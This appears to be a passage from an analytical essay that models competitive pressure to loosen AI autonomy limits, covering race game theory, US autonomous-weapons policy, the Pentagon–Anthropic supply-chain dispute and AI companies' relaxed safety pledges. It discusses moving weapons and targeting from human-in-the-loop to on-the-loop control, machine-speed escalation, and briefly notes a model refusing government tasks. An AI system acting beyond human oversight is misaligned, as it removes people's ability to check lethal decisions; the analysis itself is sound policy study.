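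People in this position can also talk themselves into defecting. In 1903 a British army officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memo on building a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. He considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. If both built, Britain would spend a lot of money and be no better off, but it would be much worse off if Russia built alone, so he favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

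### A game with two sides

Two rivals each choose whether to keep a narrow operating envelope or to widen it. Let *a* be the gain from widening alone, *b* the loss from staying narrow while the rival widens, and *k* the expected cost of one's own accidents after widening. The payoffs to one side are:

| | Rival stays narrow | Rival widens |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay narrow** | 0 | −*b* |
| **Widen** | *a* − *k* | −*k* |

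Widening is the better choice when *a* is greater than *k* if the rival stays narrow, and when *b* is greater than *k* if the rival widens. The outcome therefore depends on how *k* compares with *a* and *b*.

If *k* is below both *a* and *b*, each side widens its limits whatever the other does. Both end up with −*k* when they could both have had 0. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Promises don't help, because even a side that fully trusted its rival would widen.

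If *k* is between *a* and *b*, the game is a Stag Hunt. A side that widens alone ends up worse off, so two sides that both stay narrow have no reason to move. Once both have widened, neither wants to be the only one to go back. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the sides trust each other.

If *k* is above both *a* and *b*, neither side widens, whatever the other does, so the limits need no treaty or inspection. If *k* is above *b* but below *a*, each side wants to be the only one that widens, but would stay narrow if the other widened first. Game theorists call this Chicken, and it tends to end with one side wide and the other narrow.

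With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *k* = 2, the game is a Stag Hunt. Widening alone yields −1, both widening yields −2 each, and staying narrow against a wide rival yields −4. If one side puts the chance that its rival will widen at *q*, staying narrow is worth −*qb* on average and widening is worth (1 − *q*)*a* − *k*. Widening looks better once *q* exceeds (*k* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*), which is one third here. So a side that thinks its rival has a 60 per cent chance of keeping to its limits still widens.

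If *a* rises to 3, widening alone yields 1, and the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both sides widen and lose 2. Only the reward for going first has changed; neither side has become more suspicious or careless. The limits also become more fragile before they break, as the critical value of *q* falls to one fifth at *a* = 1.5 and to zero at *a* = 2. A larger *b* makes them more fragile too. With *a* back at 1 and *b* at 10, the critical value is one ninth. That fits Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited is the main driver of the dilemma.

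Jervis also noted that players who meet repeatedly may cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With *a* = 3, a side that widens alone gains 1 in the first round, then loses 2 in every later round once its rival has followed. Widening alone is therefore worthwhile only if that side values each round at less than a third of the one before. But this assumes that the rival notices at once, and a weapon's autonomy may be a software setting that outsiders cannot see. If noticing takes twelve rounds, restraint holds only if each round counts for at least 91 per cent of the one before, and few governments are that patient.

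Confidence and mission need also affect this game. Officials act on their estimate of *k*, which a clean record can push well below the true value, and a desperate mission raises *a* and *b*. If *k* is really 2 but both armies estimate it at 0.5 after a thousand uneventful runs, they will behave as if they were in a Prisoner's Dilemma even with *a* = 1.

### Models of technology races

A real developer has more than two choices. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build a transformative AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so caution slows a team down. A disaster leaves every team with 0. Otherwise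 the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader picks safety *s*, the other team can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The other team therefore does better by undercutting if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/*e* without being undercut, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.6, that chance is 40 per cent. If the teams are equally capable, they undercut each other until safety falls to zero.

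Knowing the rival's position makes this race more dangerous on average. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and *e* = 1, the average lead is a third and two fully informed teams face an average disaster risk of 67 per cent. Two teams that know neither capability each choose a safety level of one half, for a risk of 50 per cent. The risk is higher with full information because two random capabilities are more often close together than far apart, and teams that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and more enmity can raise the danger.

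When real people compete, being level with a rival may not be the worst position for safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led people playing a simplified race to make unsafe choices. In the two-team model, by contrast, a team that is far enough behind cannot gain by cutting its safety.

Better information can also reduce risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, start from a similar choice, in which a state divides its effort between raising its chance of winning and making the technology safe. Drawing on earlier models, they note that a state that overestimates its rival may overinvest in capability and add to the risk. A state that learns it is far behind may give up the race, lowering the risk.

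Under Armstrong's formula, a leader who is ahead by 0.6 but believes the lead is 0.2 will pick a safety level of 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 80 per cent. Publishing the true gap therefore lowers the risk when rivals are further apart than they fear, but raises it when they are closer than they had realised. Whether two armies should show each other their autonomous weapons depends on which case they are in, and they can't know that beforehand.

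More recent models differ on whether a big enough disaster would stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race however large the catastrophe is, provided that it hits all of them and the winner gains a large advantage. The two-sided game gives a similar result if each side's accidents also do damage *x* to the other side. Against a rival that has widened, staying narrow then yields −*b* − *x* and widening yields −*k* − *x*. Because *x* appears in both, it doesn't affect the choice. With *a* = 3, *b* = 4, *k* = 2 and *x* = 100, both sides widen and each loses 102.

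Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. They weigh the winner's advantage against the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In the game, this requires a country's own entry into the race to add enough to the danger it faces that the cost belongs in *k* and doesn't cancel out. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high, firms stop if and only if their rivals stop, which is the Stag Hunt again. If firms can monitor each other only imperfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds on hoping the other will quit first.

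Most of these models assume that the first competitor to finish takes the prize. Competition over operating envelopes rarely works that way. If one army lets its drones choose targets in March, the other can do the same in June, so the models probably overstate the pressure on drone units and software companies to loosen limits. They may better fit the race to build the most powerful AI systems.

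### Speed and escalation

In weapons, the most common argument for a large *b* is speed. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that a remotely controlled weapon has to wait for its signal to reach the operator and for the reply to come back. A weapon that decides on board avoids this delay and should beat one that doesn't. They quote Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete.

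The work describes two sides with different values of *k*. A rival with *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.5 widens its limits whatever anyone else does. The more careful side, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *k* = 2, would never have widened first, but now it loses 4 if it keeps its limits and 2 if it widens them, so it widens too. Trust can't help, because the rival will widen regardless.

If both sides widen their limits, their machines also react to each other, which Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist, see as the greater danger. They imagine two swarms deployed close together in a crisis. The software has a fraction of a second to evade or fire back, so it could start a fight by mistaking a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. In a similar commercial case in 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced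 at 23.7 million dollars. If one program always priced its copy just under the other's, and the other always priced its copy a quarter higher, each round would raise both prices by about 25 per cent, and a hundred-dollar book would reach 23.7 million dollars in about 55 rounds.

Suppose that each swarm answers an attack with 1.25 times the force it met, and that an exchange takes half a second. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand the situation will have missed twenty exchanges, and the last will be almost 90 times as strong as the first. If each side answers with 0.9 times the force, the fight fades to an eighth of its starting strength in the same time. Whether the fight grows or fades depends on both programs together, and neither army can test its software against the enemy's, which is secret, a point Altmann and Sauer also make. An army could therefore follow every step of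 evidence-based widening on its own ranges and still have no evidence about what matters most, which is how its software will interact with the enemy's.

Stock markets have the same problem and a partial remedy. When automated trading helped cause the "flash crash" of May 2010, circuit breakers suspended the high-speed trades. But no authority can impose circuit breakers on two rival armies, as an exchange can on its traders. The Cold War powers survived their own false alarms partly because missiles took ten to thirty minutes to arrive, and people used that time to check the warnings.

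The danger of escalation adds a loss, *i*, only when both sides have widened, so each side's payoff is then −*k* − *i*. Unlike the shared damage *x*, this loss doesn't cancel out, because a side can avoid it by staying narrow. With *a* = 3, *b* = 4, *k* = 2 and *i* = 3, a side facing a wide rival loses 5 by widening and 4 by staying narrow, so the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes Chicken. One side now keeps its limits, but only because the other has dropped its own and gained 1 by doing so. Jervis notes that in Chicken each player tries to convince the other that he will not back down. A side could do that by handing the decision to software early and letting the rival know, so the fear of escalation may make both sides hurry.

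In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they have time to think may adopt nuclear launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack. They may also authorise commanders in advance to fire. Either would widen the envelope for nuclear weapons. Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt this. Militaries want systems that work and that they can control, and no large set of real nuclear attacks exists on which to train an early-warning system. Faster detection might even give leaders more time to decide.

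Horowitz thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether a state is confident that it could strike back after a first attack. In the game, such a state has a small *b*. It loses little by being slower, so it can keep its limits while its rival loosens them. He acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces. Still, if he is right, a country worried about pressure on its limits could make itself more resilient, for example by dispersing its launchers or stocking more interceptors, without having to persuade its rival of anything.

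### Does wider autonomy give an advantage?

The argument from rivalry holds only if *a* and *b* are large, which people have often assumed rather than shown. Autonomy clearly helps against incoming missiles, when a person has only seconds to respond. Elsewhere, fighting at machine speed can also bring a quicker defeat, as Horowitz warned in a seminar reported in NTI's *Risky Business*. Neither the hit rates of Ukraine's drones nor the output of auto mode's users shows how much removing human approval adds by itself.

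Horowitz describes "hype periods", early in the life of a technology, when people think it works better than it does. During them, armies overestimate *a* and *b* and underestimate *k*, and all three errors encourage them to widen the limits. Later there may be a "trust gap", when the technology has become better than its reputation. The hype period for the drone kits that Ukrainian crews bought and abandoned in 2024 lasted about three months.

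The advantage may also not last. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy and vulnerable to theft. With *a* = 3 and *k* = 2, an army that widens its limits alone gains 1 a month. If the enemy catches up after six months, the army has gained 6, but it then loses 2 a month, which cancels the gain in three more months. This is a reason not to widen first, but it is much less useful to an army whose enemy has already done so.

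### Is the rival really moving?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists four assumptions behind the case for a race to artificial general intelligence, including the belief that some other actor is racing or soon will be. In the game, that belief matters when *k* lies between *a* and *b*. If *k* is below both, a side would widen its limits even if its rival kept its own, so an official who blames the rival is giving the wrong reason. A useful question for such an official is whether the change would still look attractive if the rival were certain to keep its limits.

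Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI at CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "there is no AI arms race." In an arms race in the ordinary sense, rivals drive each other's military spending up unusually fast. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly one per cent of the American defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which armed forces compete over who can absorb the technology best.

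He is probably right about the label, but spending is a poor guide to operating envelopes. A company pays nothing to change a default, and an army may need only an order. Two armies could loosen every limit they have without any change in their budgets.

Scharre's other point is a stronger objection to the argument from rivalry. He warns that believing in a race can make competitors cut corners on testing, which is the real danger for each country according to a summary of an earlier essay of his, from CNAS (2019). With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *k* = 2, an official who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival will widen stays narrow. If a year of headlines about an arms race raises that estimate to 40 per cent, the official widens, though the rival has done nothing. The rival may then respond to this real change. Scharre told TIME that his worry about accidents is a minority view in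 national security, where people tend to put staying ahead of competitors first.

The first atomic bomb shows how long a belief about a rival can persist after the facts change. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), physicists meeting at Berkeley in 1942 discussed whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. The calculation that raised this fear was flawed, but some concern lasted until the first test. The United States went ahead partly because it feared a German bomb. Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended that race, but the test still took place ten weeks later. The continuing war with Japan gave the United States other reasons to proceed.

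Evidence about Russia's drones is better than the Allies' evidence about Germany was, because Ukrainians recover the wreckage. So far it shows movement but not mass use. A Ukrainian planner should therefore set *q* fairly high for next year and lower for this month. Documents in which armies and companies cite their rivals are weaker evidence, because the writers want a budget or a launch approved.

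### Who pays for the accidents?

In the game, *k* covers only the accident losses of the side that widens. Race models differ a good deal on who bears such losses. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster ruins everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that safe players give up some payoff and move more slowly, while unsafe players move faster and bear the whole risk themselves. This last assumption makes restraint easier, because a careless player can't pass the damage on.

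Real accidents fall between the two. When a Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, the coalition lost its own people, and the US Army restricted automatic fire afterwards. Altmann and Sauer mention the risk of very fast friendly fire as a reason for armed forces to keep a person in the chain. But when the drone hit a block of flats in Zaporizhzhia, Russia lost almost nothing except the drone. The same software can have a high *k* over its owner's bases and a low one over an enemy city.

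Let *K* be the full cost of the accidents to everyone and *h* the share that falls on the side that widened, so that *k* = *hK*. Take *K* = 10, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4. If the side that widens bears 5 per cent of the cost, *k* is 0.5 and both sides widen. At 20 per cent, *k* is 2 and the outcome depends on whether the sides trust each other. At 50 per cent, *k* is 5 and the limits hold without any agreement. The machines and the accident rate are the same in all three cases. For a coding agent, contracts and courts can raise *h* by making the vendor pay when the agent deletes a customer's data, but hardly anyone can raise it between armies at war.

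## Rivalry in practice: military policy and AI companies' commitments

When an official says a rival forced them to loosen a limit, outsiders can partly check the claim. If it is true, the rival should have done something specific, the official should have known about it, and the change should address that action better than it addresses the official's other complaints. Outsiders can also ask whether the change would still appeal if the rival kept its limits. American policy on autonomous weapons is a good test case because officials have cited competitors for years and written down much of their reasoning.

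### Directive 3000.09, 2012 to 2023

The first version of the American directive, from November 2012, was mainly about accidents. Its aim, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead a weapon to attack unintended targets. It listed hacking by enemies as one of many possible causes of failure.

The directive's central test is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with proper care and within the law of war, but need not control it by hand. People often wrongly think the test requires someone to approve each shot. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between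 weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. An officer who sends a loitering munition to hunt radars inside a ten-kilometre box could pass the test without seeing the radar it hits. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

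The senior review is the firmer check. Officials including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon for development, then again for fielding. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator steers by wire. A piloted fibre-optic drone would probably be exempt too, which makes sense because the pilot watches until impact.

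Outsiders know little about how often officials use the review or waive it for urgent need. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, the Pentagon said it couldn't comment on the process for any particular weapon. Congress has since required the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, with the reasons for it, and to report every year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the country has approved and deployed. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about every waiver. Committee staff could therefore notice repeated waivers for the same kind of weapon, though the public probably couldn't.

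Officials were already citing rivals in these years. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have said the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Despite this concern, the declared envelope barely changed in more than ten years. The 2023 revision of the rule came eleven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Horowitz, who then ran the responsible Pentagon office, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart of the review and a working group to guide officials through it, but no major new limits, as Breaking Defense reported in a later article.

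### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces decide what to fire at. It didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it and NDTV carried the story. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to on-the-loop "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

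Rivalry is a stated reason for the changes, but a vague one. The passages that Bloomberg quotes name no adversary, weapon or date, and the word "may" leaves open whether anything has happened yet. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and a forward-looking assessment. According to the doctrine, AI will also shorten the time between spotting a target and shooting at it. Commanders would want that against an enemy with no AI, so the changes would probably look attractive even if every rival kept its limits.

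The doctrine concerns the targeting process, including software that proposes and compares targets, and authorises no particular weapon. Officials have read Directive 3000.09 as covering weapons rather than software of that kind, so AI could start to initiate more of the targeting process without any system going to senior review.

The doctrine does warn that the military must avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and that relying on AI alone raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines. It doesn't supply those guidelines. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could also prevent mistakes, for example by automatically checking a proposed target against public maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. This is a good argument for adding software to the process, but not for removing the person, who is still needed to review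 the mismatch.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This could be consistent with the new chapter, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But the word "critical" could exclude many decisions, and Patriot's automatic mode fires at targets unless an operator stops it, so the official presumably didn't count Patriot as AI. The statement is also only a press comment. It describes a practised envelope narrower than the declared one, and the Pentagon could abandon that practice at any time without breaking the directive.

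### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

The order to rewrite the directive came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. Its opening section blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI and for dependence on single vendors. It then claims that competitors have deployed autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but names no competitor or weapon. The paragraph that orders the new directive instead gives the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems as the reason for the annual reviews.

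The complaint about competitors is partly right. The wreckage of Russian drones such as the V2U, some versions of which had no radio link, supports it fairly well, but the memorandum gives no evidence about China that a reader could check. The complaints about bureaucracy and vendors would be reasons to speed up adoption even if Russia and China did nothing objectionable.

Under the terms the memorandum sets for the new directive, AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor on the loop would meet that definition. Someone who reads the log an hour later and corrects the software for next time might also meet it, because the definition doesn't require the correction to come before the harm. The definition of robustness is stricter because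 it covers performance "outside intended operating conditions", where a clean record gives the least evidence. The old test, "appropriate levels of human judgment", doesn't appear in the memorandum, and the new directive could keep it alongside the new terms or drop it.

Nobody outside the government can yet tell whether a particular act by a rival lay behind the revision. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. In late September RBC-Ukraine, relaying a Washington Post report, described the revision as still under way, and no public version seems to have appeared by early December. It could be late, or the Pentagon could have finished it without publishing it, although it would then have had to explain the change to the defence committees within 30 days. The 2023 text remains the latest public statement of the limits. The explanation to Congress, when it comes, will be the best evidence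 of whether a rival's act prompted the change.

### Objections and oversight

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth to object to a hurried update. In the letter, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he argued that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths in allied countries, and that those countries might then restrict American use of their bases and airspace. He added that an enemy could deliberately provoke such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too fast. He asked for answers by 26 June to six questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed that danger and whether allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory.

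Gallego answers the argument from rivalry without denying that the United States has dangerous competitors. He says that accidents would weaken the country against them, which raises the loss that a side bears itself when it widens its limits (*k* in the game). For example, the United States could lose a base in an allied country after a strike on a neighboring village. He doesn't estimate how likely this is.

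Congress has started to write its own limits. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the annual defence bill meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, July 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A statute would be much harder to loosen than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

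Meanwhile, the office that checks the Pentagon's existing AI guidelines is understaffed. For a report published on 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. According to an NPR story on the report, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the projects after deployment. The Responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three posts, or about one for every hundred projects.

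GAO looked at only ten projects. Even if it had chosen them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent across all projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which come from a memo and aren't binding rules. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, on staffing and on clearer responsibilities. NPR found that the Pentagon hadn't carried them out by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published its report. The unfilled posts are more worrying, because the report says the Pentagon is unlikely to fill them.

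Hegseth made the argument from rivalry most clearly in a speech at SpaceX in January. He called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In the game, this means that a player loses more by staying narrow while a rival widens than it does from its own accidents. That may be true for some weapons. But the GAO survey suggests the Pentagon is poorly placed to know how much harm accidents would do, if three officials in ten can't say whether anyone will be watching.

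On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to bring autonomous and robotic systems to all the armed forces. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he justified it by saying that the pace of war was changing faster than the process to support it, and that cheap computing and advanced manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons. The war in Ukraine clearly influenced this, but it showed that cheap drones work, largely in the hands of a country the United States has armed. An army can adopt cheap drones and still require a person to confirm every target.

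The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that its commander needs Senate confirmation and the special buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a 30 November memo that sets 7 January as the date for sending Trump a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

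Creating a command may well affect later decisions, even though it doesn't loosen any limit on what a drone may attack. Officers whose careers depend on fielding autonomous systems will have a say whenever someone proposes restricting one, and the Responsible AI division will presumably have fewer people involved.

### What Britain, China and Russia have declared

If rivals had forced the United States to loosen its limits, the rivals' declared positions might show it. Britain, an ally, uses stricter wording than the American directive. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), its Ministry of Defence opposed systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. British governments have also resisted a new treaty, arguing that existing law is enough.

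China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons. In a paper for UN talks in 2022, China called weapons unacceptable if they were lethal, ran without human intervention from start to finish, couldn't be switched off, killed indiscriminately and could learn to exceed what people expected of them. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so such a ban would restrict China very little. The position barely addresses a drone that chooses which tanks to attack and can be recalled. How far China's forces follow even this position is unknown.

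Russia has declared the fewest limits. It opposes a binding treaty, and in December 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. The article, which relays the Washington Post, also reports that American and Russian diplomats together removed a clause from a UN draft that would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. If the two countries were loosening their limits only out of fear of each other, they should have some interest in a shared rule, at least if each could check that the other kept it. They may have doubted they could, since it is hard to verify from outside that a person checked a target, or both may simply want the freedom to strike without that check.

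The public record does not show that any particular act by a rival caused an American limit to loosen. The doctrine, the memorandum and Hegseth's speech all cite rivalry, but none identifies a dated event that prompted a change. Officials may have classified evidence of such an event, and a general sense of competition can speed up a decision without being recorded as a cause. Still, the other reasons officials give would be enough to explain most of what they have done.

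### Limits set by a supplier

Until 2026, the companies that sold commercial AI to the American military also set limits on its use. The directive permits fully autonomous weapons after testing and review, but a company's terms could forbid them. The military can use a company's model only for what both military rules and the company's terms allow. Either party can narrow this envelope alone, but can widen it alone only to uses that the other already allows. A company that dropped its ban on fully autonomous weapons would therefore widen the envelope by itself, because the directive already permits them.

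In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Reports had linked Claude to the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the department was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to block some uses. The Pentagon reportedly asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

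Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the most capable AI systems weren't reliable enough to power them yet. This is an argument for widening the limits as evidence of reliability improves, with the company as one judge of that evidence.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its products in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a district judge in California ruled for the company, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted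 two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The appeals court's reasoning matters for any supplier that wants to set limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's note, says the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited cases, later resolved by Anthropic, in which the model had refused government tasks. Almost any vendor of a large AI model also trains and updates it, and the model will sometimes refuse tasks.

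The designation still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had stretched a law written for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse.

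Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026, a repost). This complaint is much broader than the two refusals. Anthropic's general policy does forbid weapons design, but the Congressional Research Service reported that the company was ready to adapt its policies for the Pentagon. Either that offer was narrower than it sounds, or Michael was describing the standard terms.

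As of April, the Pentagon wasn't publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, the use Anthropic had refused. Claude did help with targeting that Anthropic's terms allowed. Fakti.bg, citing the Washington Post, reports that the military used Anthropic's AI against nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

NSPM-11 made the government's position in this dispute general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up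 to a year, for reasons such as urgent operations or testing. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

The ban on preventing use most obviously covers a remote off switch. It might also cover a contract clause that forbids a use, backed by a model that refuses it. If agencies read the ban that way, *V* disappears and the envelope becomes *M*.

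The government has a serious argument. A company can't see classified information, voters can't remove its managers, and a weapon that stopped working mid-battle because of a dispute over terms would endanger the people relying on it. But Congress hasn't legislated on how the Pentagon may use AI models, so a vendor's terms were one of the few limits the Pentagon couldn't change alone. The vendor also knows a good deal about how its model fails. A clause against switching off a system mid-operation would address the government's strongest concern and still let a company refuse, beforehand, to sell a model for a particular use.

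Rivalry between suppliers matters in this dispute, though rivalry with a foreign power hardly does. A buyer with several vendors can choose the one with the loosest terms, so a limit holds only if all of them keep it. If each of four companies has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the limit under pressure, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to buy from multiple vendors. This sensibly protects against a single company failing, but it weakens each company's limits.

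### Promises about a company's own conduct

AI companies also make promises about their own conduct. An operating envelope limits what one system may do without asking, while a company's safety policy limits what the company may train or release, and with which safeguards. A change to the policy can therefore affect every system built on the next model. Outsiders also find it harder to check whether a company follows its policy. Any user can see whether Claude Code asks before it runs a command, but only the company knows how carefully it tested a model before release.

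In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for its riskiest models. A new clause lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

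OpenAI's promise is better than a vague appeal to competition because somebody could verify its trigger. A rival would have to release something, and OpenAI would have to say so. But the condition about overall risk may be easy to meet at the worst time. Once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one adds less risk than the first, so OpenAI could cite the rival's release to argue that loosening was harmless. The trigger also depends on the least careful company. If each of four rivals independently has a one-in-ten chance of such a release in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 34 per cent. If the rivals have similar clauses, each adjustment can then justify the next.

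The clause makes rivalry a written condition for loosening a limit. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an adjustment under it, and there is no public sign that a rival has met the condition.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

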